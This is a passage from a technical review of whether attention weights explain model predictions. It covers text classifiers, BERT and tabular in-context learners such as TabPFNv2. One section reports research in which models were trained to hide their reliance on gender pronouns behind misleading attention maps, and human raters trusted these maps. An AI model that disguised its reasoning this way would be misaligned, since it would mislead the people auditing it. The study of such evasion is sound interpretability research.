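| Artificial questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

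The weights agreed much better with the gradients in the averaging models, and their agreement with leave-one-out effects was also higher, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the problem. The model computes each weight from a state that may depend on every word, but a heatmap shows the weight as if it belonged to one word.

A low τ is weaker evidence than it looks, because leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. In the earlier example with context points A, B and C, the weights were the exact effects of changing the labels, but they order only two of the three pairs the same way as the sizes of the leave-one-out effects. This gives a τ of 0.33, similar to the values for many of the recurrent classifiers.

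However, this can't easily explain the gap between the two encoders, since the same kind of comparison was used for the averaging models. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a long text may add noise and lower τ, but the averaging models processed those words too. Leave-one-out effects agreed better with gradients than with attention on every dataset except one. The contrast between encoders is therefore the most useful result here for in-context learners, whose context points may or may not exchange information before the target attends to them.

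### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but not the states. They randomly shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the model's output. For many texts this change was small, even when one word had held much of the weight. In one film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, and the model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.6 percentage points.

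Jain and Wallace then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. The divergence was often close to this maximum. For the film review, the search found a map that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave almost the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so presenting either map as the reason for the output is misleading.

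The clearest exception was diabetes diagnosis. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output. The researchers suggest that a few words in these notes are strong evidence of the diagnosis, so the model needs to give them enough weight.

### How many weights had to go

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the states entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how those states relate to the original words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the output layer. Their models classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes.

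Some of these models attend first to words and then to whole sentences, so the final attention layer usually covers ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the sentence with the largest weight with that of removing another sentence at random. In 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer. This supports using attention weights to rank sentences by importance, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the decision.

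They also removed states one at a time until the decision changed, and compared several orders of removal. One order ranked states by attention weight, from largest to smallest. Another ranked them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, starting with the states whose weights would most strengthen the decision if increased. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

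The amount of mixing before the attention layer also mattered here. When recurrent models attended directly to hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of them. They had to remove far fewer when the encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and fewer still without an encoder, where attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

If the decision changes only after many inputs are removed, that doesn't show that the attention weights are wrong. Several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sport, just as several context points may have the same label. The comparison between removal orders is stronger evidence against the weights, because redundancy delays the change in any order. The gradient may do better partly because it has a sign. A sentence that counts against the decision can have a large attention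 weight, and removing it early only makes the decision firmer.

### Weights that belong to a trained model

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, finding the low correlations convincing but rejecting the argument from swapped weights. A model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights directly, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. They also ran a separate search for every text, which gave them a great deal of freedom in choosing weights. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match one probability.

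Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original false. The wave example supports this objection. Suppose three crest points have label 0.80 and one trough point has label −0.60, and the prediction is the weighted average of the labels. The first crest has a weight of 0.9 and the trough 0.1, so the prediction is 0.66. Moving the 0.9 to the third crest gives the same prediction, although the divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.62, or 90% of the maximum. The original map is still correct about the original model, because raising the first crest's label by 0.10 raises that model's prediction by 0.09, while raising the third crest's label doesn't change it.

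They also wanted better baselines. If a model does equally well with uniform weights, its learned weights are a poor test case for either side. If training the same model from a different random start changes the attention map substantially, an adversarial map must differ by more than that to be surprising. An adversary should be a single trained model whose parameters produce the alternative weights for every text.

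In the first of these tests, fixing the weights at uniform values hardly affected performance on the two news tasks. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped both datasets. The first two rows below show the scores for the remaining four.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
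|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

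The other rows come from a network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights from various sources. Weights from the ordinary recurrent model helped this network more than weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights must therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are arbitrary.

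Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the model from different random starts to measure how much attention maps vary between training runs. The maps were quite stable on short film reviews. They already varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's very different maps for these patients are less impressive.

Finally, they trained adversarial models to match an ordinary model's predictions while making their own attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than searching for different weights one text at a time. On long film reviews, one adversary's attention weights diverged from the original model's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69, while its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. Its F1 score was 0.905, compared with the original's 0.902. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the F1 score, but one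 of 0.646 lowered it from 0.775 to 0.690.

Weights from the adversaries were poor guides for the word-by-word network on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversaries had lost some understanding of the data. Another possible explanation is that the recurrent adversaries moved information from important words to the states of unimportant ones and attended there. Their weights would then correctly mark the states they use but would be useless to a network that can't move information between words. The guide test shows whether weights point to informative words, but it doesn't show which words a particular model depends on.

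The reply shows that a swapped map doesn't refute the original, but not that the original is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their adversarially trained models should give pause to anyone looking for one true explanation. Their results also mean that models with the same architecture can reach good accuracy on a task with different attention maps.

### Training a model to hide its attention

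Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further by choosing in advance which words the attention map should hide. In each task, the model needed a known set of words $I$ for high accuracy. They added a penalty to the training objective for giving these words any weight:

$$-\lambda\ln\left(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\right).$$

One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with labels taken from the pronouns. The table shows the total attention weight on the pronouns and the accuracy, without the penalty and with the strongest penalty ($\lambda=1$). The last column gives the accuracy of models that never saw the pronouns.

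| Model | Weight on pronouns | Weight with penalty | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over separate words | 99.2% | 0.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 66.8% |
| Recurrent | 96.8% | below 0.000001% | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| BERT, head with the largest weight | 99.7% | below 0.0001% | 100% | 99.8% | 72.8% |

The penalised models still depended on the pronouns, because they could not have reached this accuracy without them. The penalty for BERT applied to whichever head gave the pronouns the most weight, so plotting each head separately would not have revealed the dependence. In a sentiment task, however, the penalty lowered the simplest model's accuracy from 70.7% to 48.4%, about the level of guessing, while BERT's stayed above 90%.

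To find out how the information reached the output, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, so its encoder must have copied the information into the states of other words. The model that processed each word separately couldn't copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Its pronoun vectors had instead become much longer, so the pronouns contributed a lot to the output even with tiny attention weights. A norm-weighted map would help with this model but not with the recurrent one.

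They also tested tasks in which each output word depends on one particular input word. When the model had to reverse a sequence, the penalty lowered the weight on the correct input from 94.1% to 0.01%, and accuracy was 99.8%. Uniform attention reached only 88.1%, so the altered weights still helped the model. Depending on the random start of training, some of these models moved the attention peak one or two positions away from the correct word, while others put all their attention on the first state.

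Three graduate students looked at attention maps from models that distinguished surgeons from other physicians. All the models used gender to improve their accuracy. With ordinary attention maps, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the altered maps, they thought it had influenced none, yet they rated these maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). The altered maps therefore seemed plausible but didn't reflect the models' use of gender.

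Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these experiments don't show how often it produces attention maps that hide something. But it also doesn't reward a model for keeping information at its original position. If an in-context learner can move a label into a neighbouring context point without increasing its loss, its training objective doesn't favour the map that is easier to interpret.

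### Whether the score has the right sign

A word can have a large attention weight and still count against the prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by removing the input with the largest absolute score and checking whether the model becomes more or less confident. If the score is positive but the model becomes more confident without that input, the explanation has the wrong sign. Attention weights are always positive, so they fail this test whenever the top input works against the prediction.

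Liu and colleagues applied the test to text classifiers and to models that answer questions about images. They removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, blocking attention to them, or replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. For three of the nine datasets, the table gives the share of cases in which the sign was wrong.

| Score | Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | News topics | Questions about images |
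|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Multiplying by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive, yet it roughly halves the errors on Yelp. The sign therefore accounts for only part of the improvement, and some of it comes from selecting a different input. Norm-weighted attention, which is also always positive, was among the worst methods across all the tests. Errors also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the classifiers.

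The test is a fair criticism of how people interpret attention weights, because they usually take a bright cell as support for the prediction. Saying that raw attention itself has the wrong sign is a little unfair, since the weights aren't meant to indicate a sign. The removals may also produce unusual inputs, and averaging over three methods reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

For numeric predictions, multiplying an attention weight by its gradient can give the wrong sign. In the toy model with context points A, B and C, the gradient of the prediction with respect to a point's attention weight is that point's label, if we treat the weights as independent. Weight times gradient then equals the norm-weighted value from the earlier example and is positive for all three points, although removing A or B raises the prediction. The gradient with respect to the score before the softmax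 has the correct sign for all three, because it measures each label relative to the current prediction.

### Learning which heads predict removal effects

Apart from BERT, the 2019 models had one set of attention weights at the layer tested, but a modern language model has hundreds of heads, and researchers often average their maps. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that averaged attention worked well for some models and badly for others in earlier work on ContextCite, a method that attributes a model's answer to passages in its context. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry therefore learned how much to rely on each head.

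For a source $i$, which may be a word or a sentence in the context, their score is

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_i^{(\ell,h)}.$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the words of the answer. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every text. To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the context and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked these changes as closely as possible. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which required about 64,000 runs of the model.

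Giving each head its own coefficient can work better than averaging the heads. Suppose the effects of removing four sentences are 3, 1, 0 and 0. One head gives the sentences weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.90. The fourth sentence then has the highest average weight, 0.475, although removing it has no effect. With a coefficient of 1 on the first head and 0 on the second, the first sentence ranks highest and the second sentence ranks next, which matches their removal effects.

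Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested it on a reasoning model, where the task was to find which earlier thoughts had influenced the final answer. They measured how much the probability of the answer fell after they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals.

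The learned combination consistently beat the plain average on both measures. It also beat a gradient method, and it performed about as well as removing sources many times from each text and fitting a new model to the effects. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself, so they weren't just fitted to one dataset. Training started from equal coefficients, which rank sources the same way as the plain average, and the test examples were new. The comparison is therefore good evidence that attention weights contain information about dependence that averaging discards.

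This result supports a narrower claim than the faithfulness of any particular heatmap. The method used removals to discover which heads were informative, which a person looking at the maps wouldn't know in advance. It also measures average effects when half the context is missing. Suppose two sentences contain the answer and either one is enough. Removing one has an effect only when the other is absent, which happens in half of the random contexts, so each sentence gets credit for half of the full effect. A good score can therefore disagree with the leave-one-out effect in the complete context, where removing either sentence alone has no effect.

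*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also treats individual heads as separate sources of information. It uses the weights from every head to estimate how blocking a region of an image would affect a passage of the model's reasoning. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers for each pair of region and passage. Each number is an average weight per image token, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the total weight on a source. This choice matters for periodic data because the average weight over many context points at the right phase can be tiny even when their total weight is close to 1.

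Averaged attention maps can also look nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 in the successes and 0.011 in the failures, and attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal and warns against treating it as a direct measure of use.

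An analyst would need to adapt learned coefficients before using them on a numeric in-context learner. In the toy model, the sign of a leave-one-out effect depends on whether the label is above or below the prediction. A single coefficient for the head scales all the weights equally, so it can't give A a negative effect and C a positive one. Multiplying each weight by $y_i-\hat y$ first would solve this in the toy model. The analyst could also stay closer to the language-model version by measuring how much removing each point lowers the probability density of the original prediction. That would show how strongly the prediction depends on a point, but not in which direction.

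Saving computation is a weaker reason to use the method here. With 64,000 forward passes, an analyst could remove each of 100 context points separately in 640 tasks. The learned scores would be more useful as a test of the attention maps. If even the best combination of heads predicted removal effects poorly on new tasks, a heatmap of one head would be unlikely to do better across those tasks.

### The same tests on numeric contexts

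When its context points don't attend to one another, the attentive neural process of Kim and colleagues resembles the averaging models of Jain and Wallace. Each column of its attention map still refers to one context point, so the map should agree relatively well with the effects of removing points. Later layers of a transformer neural process are more like the recurrent classifiers. After several layers, every context token may contain a summary of the whole curve, such as an estimate of its height and phase. The target could then get this summary from almost any token, so shuffling the last layer's attention weights would change the prediction little, even if the model had needed particular context points in earlier layers.

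A recurrent classifier with uniform attention can do well because its states already contain the text and it only has to classify their average. But in a standard transformer neural process, the target's token begins without any label information, and different targets need different predictions from the same context. Uniform weights throughout the network would stop the model from selecting context points by phase, while uniform weights in one layer might have little effect because other layers could compensate. We therefore can't infer from the results for text how much uniform attention would harm an in-context learner. Researchers have tested this directly by imposing uniform attention on TabPFN, as the next section describes.

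Some measurements are easier when the model predicts a number. A classifier that is 99% certain can lose a lot of evidence without changing its decision, whereas a predicted number can change by any amount. Serrano and Smith counted decision changes, which has no direct equivalent for numeric outputs. The analyst can instead record the change in the predicted value and compare it with the model's predicted standard deviation, or with the change from swapping weights at random.

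If a model retrieves by phase, its prediction should change little when weights are swapped within a phase, as long as the labels there agree, and should change more when they are swapped between phases with different labels. In the example with three crests and one trough, moving weight between crests leaves the prediction at 0.66, while exchanging the weights of the first crest and the trough lowers it to −0.46. A random shuffle mixes the two kinds of swap, so a small median change would be hard to interpret.

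An analyst could also repeat the training experiments on the spectral transformer neural process. Training several copies from different random starts would show whether the phase-aligned pattern is stable. The analyst could train another copy with Pruthi and colleagues' penalty on attention to context points whose phase matches the target's. The penalised points would differ between targets, as in their sequence tasks. A sharp fall in accuracy would suggest that the model needs direct attention to matching phases. If accuracy stayed the same, phase-aligned attention would not be necessary for good predictions, although the original model might still rely on it. The analyst would then need to change the labels of the phase-matched points to find out whether the penalised model still depended on them by another route.

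## Rebuilding and disrupting predictions in tabular foundation models

If attention weights show which context points a model uses, an analyst should be able to rebuild its predictions from the weights and the context labels, and to disrupt them by replacing the weights. Biloš and colleagues tried both on TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, another transformer trained on synthetic tables. They used 49 classification datasets of 150 to 2,000 rows, mostly with 80% of the rows as context. The three models had similar average accuracies (0.854, 0.864 and 0.860), so the failure of one model doesn't explain the differences between their attention maps, though it may explain those between the plain and spectral transformer neural processes.

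### A vote over the context labels

TabPFNv2 has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and its row attention is sharpest in layer 9 on all 49 datasets. Average entropy falls from 3.126 in layer 0 to 1.756 in layer 9, so the effective number of rows falls from about 23 to about 6. Biloš and colleagues also report a mean maximum weight of 0.925 in layer 9, but this figure and the entropy can't summarise the same weights. Even with 1,600 context rows, an average entropy of 1.756 requires the largest weight to average about 0.83 or less. The 0.925 may be a maximum over several heads or targets, so it is safer to think of layer 9 as attending to a handful of rows than to just one.

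To rebuild a prediction, they let each context row vote for its own label, with a strength equal to its attention weight in layer 9. The predicted probability of class $c$ is

$$\hat p(c)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i^{(h)}\,\mathbf 1[y_i=c],$$

where $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the weight from the target to row $i$ in head $h$, $H$ is 6, and the last factor is 1 if row $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose two heads attend to two red rows and a green one. The first gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The vote for red is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75. (The formula doesn't specify which column's row map to use, but the label's column is the natural choice.)

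Across the 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. Votes based on layers 0 to 8 followed the predictions much less closely. But a high correlation can partly reflect how common each class is. If 90% of the context rows belong to one class, even a vote with equal weights gives 0.9 and 0.1 for every target, which may be close to what the model predicts. Biloš and colleagues therefore compared each correlation with those from 1,000 random reorderings of the rows. On average, the real correlation was almost seven standard deviations above the shuffled ones. On one customer dataset, however, the real correlation was 0.976 but only 1.46 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

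The correlation falls as the number of classes grows, averaging 0.93 with two classes, 0.88 with three to eight and 0.80 with ten. Biloš and colleagues suggest that the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 supply what the vote misses, and that a vote has limited capacity to represent many classes. The second suggestion makes sense because about six effective rows can't spread probability over ten classes the way an output layer can. But the number of classes isn't the only factor, since the lowest correlation in their published examples, 0.495, comes from a dataset with six classes.

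### Whether the vote meets its own criteria

Biloš and colleagues set four criteria for calling a surrogate rule faithful. Its probabilities must have an average correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, and its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's. Its chosen classes must agree with the model's at a Cohen's κ of at least 0.8, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule must also pass a test in which an intervention preserves only the components it specifies. They report that the vote meets all four criteria on 40 of the 49 datasets.

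Yet the vote's average accuracy is 0.804, 5.0 points below the model's 0.854. This is possible if the 3-point limit applies to each dataset separately. An average gap of 5.0 points over 49 datasets totals 245 points. If 40 datasets have gaps of at most 3 points, they contribute no more than 120, so the other nine must average at least about 14. If the 40 average 1 point, the nine average about 23. The vote would then approximate the model well on most datasets and badly on a few.

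But they don't apply the standard this way to Mitra. They report an average gap of 4.5 points for its vote and conclude that Mitra misses the 3-point limit. TabPFNv2's average gap exceeds that limit by even more. It is fairer to call the vote faithful to TabPFNv2 on about four-fifths of the datasets than faithful to the model in general.

### Making layer 9 uniform

A vote with equal weights gives every target the class frequencies of the context, so it always chooses the most common class. If TabPFNv2 behaves like a vote in layer 9, making the attention there uniform should reduce its accuracy to that of always guessing this class. Biloš and colleagues set every attention weight in that layer to one divided by the number of context rows and left the rest of the model unchanged. On ten classification datasets, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%. Always guessing the most common class averages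 49.8% accuracy across all 49 datasets.

The effect is much larger than in many of the earlier weight-swapping tests on recurrent text classifiers, and it shows that the model needs the pattern in layer 9. However, a collapse to around this level is not specific to attention, since accuracy on the same panel fell to 0.415 when Biloš and colleagues removed the MLP output in any one layer. Uniform weights also give the later layers an input that they may never have received in training, which could itself lower accuracy.

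The experiment also does not meet the fourth criterion, which requires keeping the component that the rule names and removing everything else. Uniform attention does the reverse. To meet the criterion, the model would have to keep predicting well with little more than the layer-9 weights and the labels. The result for the MLPs makes that unlikely, and Biloš and colleagues describe layer-9 attention as necessary but not sufficient.

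Attention is less concentrated in the regression version of TabPFNv2, which is closer to the wave example. The largest weight in layer 9 averages about 0.26, and the entropy is about 3.8, or roughly 45 effective rows. On most datasets the attention is sharpest in layers 6 and 7. Making the attention in layer 9 uniform lowered $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the model explains, from 0.789 to 0.585. The loss was substantial, but the model still predicted fairly well.

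For regression, the vote becomes an average of the context labels weighted by attention. Its correlation with the predictions averaged 0.745 over ten datasets, or 0.89 without a forest-fire dataset from which the model had learned nothing. But correlation doesn't depend on scale. In the regression version of TabICLv2, such an average from one layer had a correlation of 0.73 with the predictions, yet its own $R^2$ was 0.064, so it was almost useless as a predictor. This is probably because its values rise and fall with the predictions but stay close to the overall mean. Correlation alone therefore can't show that attention and labels are enough to reproduce a numeric prediction.

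### Votes for classes and votes for rows

The vote adds up the weights within each class. If an analyst moved one red row's weight to another red row, the vote would stay the same. A correlation of 0.89 is therefore evidence that the weights favour the right class, but it is little help in judging whether the row with the most weight in that class matters more than the others. Uniform replacement doesn't help with this either, because it changes all the weights at once.

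The rows have also exchanged information in the nine layers before layer 9, so a heatmap of that layer could mislead even while its vote stays roughly right. In the earlier two-layer example, tracing turned the last layer's weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into shares of 0.10, 0.73 and 0.17. If the first two rows are red and the third is green, the last layer's vote for red is 0.90 and the traced share is 0.83. The class totals are similar, although the last layer's weights highlight the wrong red row.

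A more selective intervention would shuffle the layer-9 weights among context rows with the same label. Under the vote rule, this wouldn't change the predictions. If accuracy fell, the model would be relying on something in those rows besides their labels. If accuracy stayed the same, how the weight is divided among rows of the same class wouldn't matter much at that layer, although it could have mattered in earlier layers.

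We also need to know whether the attention comes before the answer. TabPFNv2 might attend to relevant rows in layer 9 and compute its answer from their labels, or it might compute the answer earlier and then attend to rows whose labels agree with it. The vote would match the predictions in both cases.

Biloš and colleagues have some evidence that the model doesn't form its answer in the early layers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from a layer's internal vectors, and average accuracy jumped from 0.467 in layer 8 to 0.780 in layer 9. But they describe training the probes on context rows, which contain labels, and testing them on targets, which don't. In layers 0 to 2, accuracy was about 0.3, well below the 0.5 from always choosing the most common class. The probes had probably learned features of the labelled rows that mean something different in the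 targets. The low accuracy before layer 9 therefore doesn't show that the targets contained no information about their class.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, trained probes on the test rows instead. They gave TabPFN v2 simple regression tasks, such as $z=a\cdot b+c$, and could read the final answer from the target's label token as early as layer 5. The model's own output layer, applied to the intermediate vectors, didn't produce the right answer until around layer 8. So on these tasks an answer exists several layers before the layer where Biloš and colleagues found the vote. This makes an early answer a serious possibility for classification on real tables too, though it doesn't settle the question.

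They also found that probes could read the product $a\cdot b$ from the middle layers, which they interpret as the model computing the product first and then adding $c$. A simpler explanation is that, because $a\cdot b=z-c$, a linear probe can recover the product from any layer that contains the answer and $c$, whether or not the model ever computed it. The timing doesn't favour their interpretation, since the answer becomes readable in layer 5, before the probe's score for the product rises sharply in layer 6. In the label token alone, the product and the inputs are readable from about layer 5. A probe also can't show that the model uses the product. Testing that would require changing the product inside the model and checking whether the answer changed with it.

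Gupta and colleagues tried to read coefficients from the model's activations, which bears on whether the model fits a curve to the whole context. If the model estimated the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of $z=\alpha x+\beta y$ and stored them in a standard form, one probe should work for many datasets. They ran the model separately on many such datasets, and a probe trained on the combined activations did badly. A probe did well when they merged the datasets into one context, with an extra column to show which coefficients applied, but they suspect it recognised the individual datasets rather than reading the coefficients. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports a similar lack of transfer in TabPFN-2.5, where adding a direction computed from one set of samples barely improved the predictions for another. Neither result rules out fitting, because the model could store its coefficients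 differently for each context.

### Equal accuracy without sharp attention

Biloš and colleagues found no sharp attention in any of the 12 blocks that TabICLv2 applies to its row vectors. The attention weights were almost unrelated to the distance between rows, with rank correlations below 0.08 in every block. After controlling for that distance, attention weights were no higher for rows of the target's own class on any of the 49 datasets.

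A simple rule still reproduces the model's predictions. Let $z_i$ be the final vector of context row $i$. The rule averages these vectors over the $n_c$ context rows of each class and assigns a target to the class with the nearest average:

$$\mu_c=\frac1{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \hat c=\arg\min_c\lVert z_t-\mu_c\rVert .$$

Biloš and colleagues then applied each model's rules to the other models. The table gives average accuracies on the 49 datasets, with the rule they propose for each model in bold.

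| Model | Its own prediction | Attention-weighted vote | Nearest class average | Five nearest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | **0.804** | 0.523 | 0.547 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | **0.854** | 0.856 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | **0.815** | 0.769 | 0.789 |

The vote fails on TabICLv2 and the class averages fail on TabPFNv2, so two models with nearly the same accuracy form their predictions differently. For TabICLv2, the vote used the block with the sharpest attention on each dataset. Using the most accurate layer for each dataset instead raised the vote's accuracy only to 0.601.

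The table also shows why a surrogate can succeed without identifying the context points the model uses. For TabICLv2, a vote among the five context rows nearest to the target in the final representation does as well as the class averages. The class-average rule gives every row in a class equal influence. Removing row $i$ moves its class average by $(\mu_c-z_i)/(n_c-1)$, so with 100 rows in the class, the average moves by only 1/99 of that row's distance from it. The vote ignores all but five rows, and removing one of those five could change the prediction. When rows of the same class form tight clusters, the two rules nearly always choose the same class, so we can't use their accuracy to decide which description is better.

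TabICLv2 uses the context even though its attention is flat. Removing the label information lowered its accuracy by 44 points, and shuffling the labels reduced its accuracy to chance. The tests with uniform weights show that the model also needs attention.

| Model and task | Where the attention was made uniform | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, classification (accuracy) | First block | 0.023 |
| | Last block | 0.002 |
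| | First six blocks | 0.073 |
| | Last six blocks | 0.125 |
| | All twelve blocks | 0.290 |
| TabICLv2, regression ($R^2$) | First block | 0.776 |
| | Second block | 0.618 |
| | Last block | 0.004 |

For classification, no single block is necessary, because the others can compensate. Making attention uniform in all twelve lowers accuracy by 29 points to 0.572. A linear probe on the vectors entering the first block reaches 0.812, so much of the class information is already present before these blocks, and part of the loss may come from disturbing that information rather than from missing attention. An analyst who tested one block at a time would wrongly conclude that attention between rows hardly matters, just as someone who removed one of several identical context points might wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

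In the regression version, by contrast, attention is nearly uniform in every block. Its average entropy is between 6.53 and 6.66, and the maximum for 1,024 rows is 6.93, so the effective number of rows is between about 685 and 780. Yet making attention in the first block exactly uniform reduces $R^2$ from 0.805 to 0.029, though the effect varies widely between datasets. Either small departures from uniform weights must matter a great deal there, or a few heads must have sharp patterns that the average hides. In either case, the averaged map shows almost no structure in a layer that the model needs.

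Mitra falls between the other two. Like TabPFNv2, it has a token for every cell, but it keeps the labels in a separate slot. The vote has an average correlation of 0.89 with Mitra's predictions and is the best of the simple rules in the table, but class averages and nearest rows also work fairly well. In version 1, the vote is almost equally accurate in layers 8, 9, 10 and 12. In version 1.1, which has the same architecture but different training data, it works best in layer 12 and is about 8 points worse in layer 9. The best layer for the vote in one model may therefore not be the best in another.

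When Biloš and colleagues also switched off all of Mitra's row attention on a dataset about balancing scales, accuracy fell from 0.954 to 0.080. They take this as support for the vote, but context labels can reach a target only through row attention, so any algorithm that used the labels would fail without it.

### Flipping the labels of central rows

If a model's prediction works like a vote among context rows, false labels on influential rows should lower its accuracy. Biloš and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the most central 15% of context rows, which they call hubs. They chose hubs by their closeness to other context rows, not by attention weight, although one passage describes them as the "most-attended points". To check whether the damage was specific to these models, they trained an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the same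 altered data. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 24 datasets for this alteration and two of their others.

| Change to the context | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra v1.1 | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of central rows flipped | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Labels near the class boundary flipped | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −2.9 | −2.3 |
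| Feature values replaced by their ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −7.6 |

Biloš and colleagues argue that TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lose more than the neural network because of how they form predictions. The evidence is thin. The 95% intervals for the losses overlap considerably, at 2.1 to 5.5 points for TabPFNv2 and 1.6 to 4.0 for the network. XGBoost, which has no attention, lost more than any of the transformers. TabICLv2 lost nearly as much as TabPFNv2, although the vote doesn't describe it at all.

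TabPFNv2 also lost only 3.7 points of accuracy, less than expected if each prediction came from a single context row. In that case, with two classes and central rows chosen no more often than others, flipping 15% of the labels would reverse 15% of the predictions. A model that was right 88% of the time would then lose about 11 points, after counting the wrong predictions that became right. The loss should be larger still if targets attended more to central rows than to others. The observed loss fits better with several rows contributing to each prediction, or with earlier layers correcting labels that disagree with their neighbours.

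To test the attention map more closely, an analyst could flip the labels of the rows with the most weight for a particular target and, separately, the labels of the same number of low-weight rows with the same original labels. Comparing the effects on the prediction would show whether the map distinguishes important rows from unimportant ones, which a comparison with XGBoost can't. The analyst should take the weights from the unaltered context, since changing labels can change the attention.

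Biloš and colleagues attribute the result for ranks to the loss of distances between feature values, which their surrogate rules depend on. This doesn't explain why XGBoost's performance fell by 7.6 points, since decision trees use only the order of the values and another order-preserving change didn't hurt XGBoost. The context and the targets may have received ranks on different scales, in which case all the models faced a mismatch between the two as well as a loss of distances.

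### Sharp heads and necessary heads

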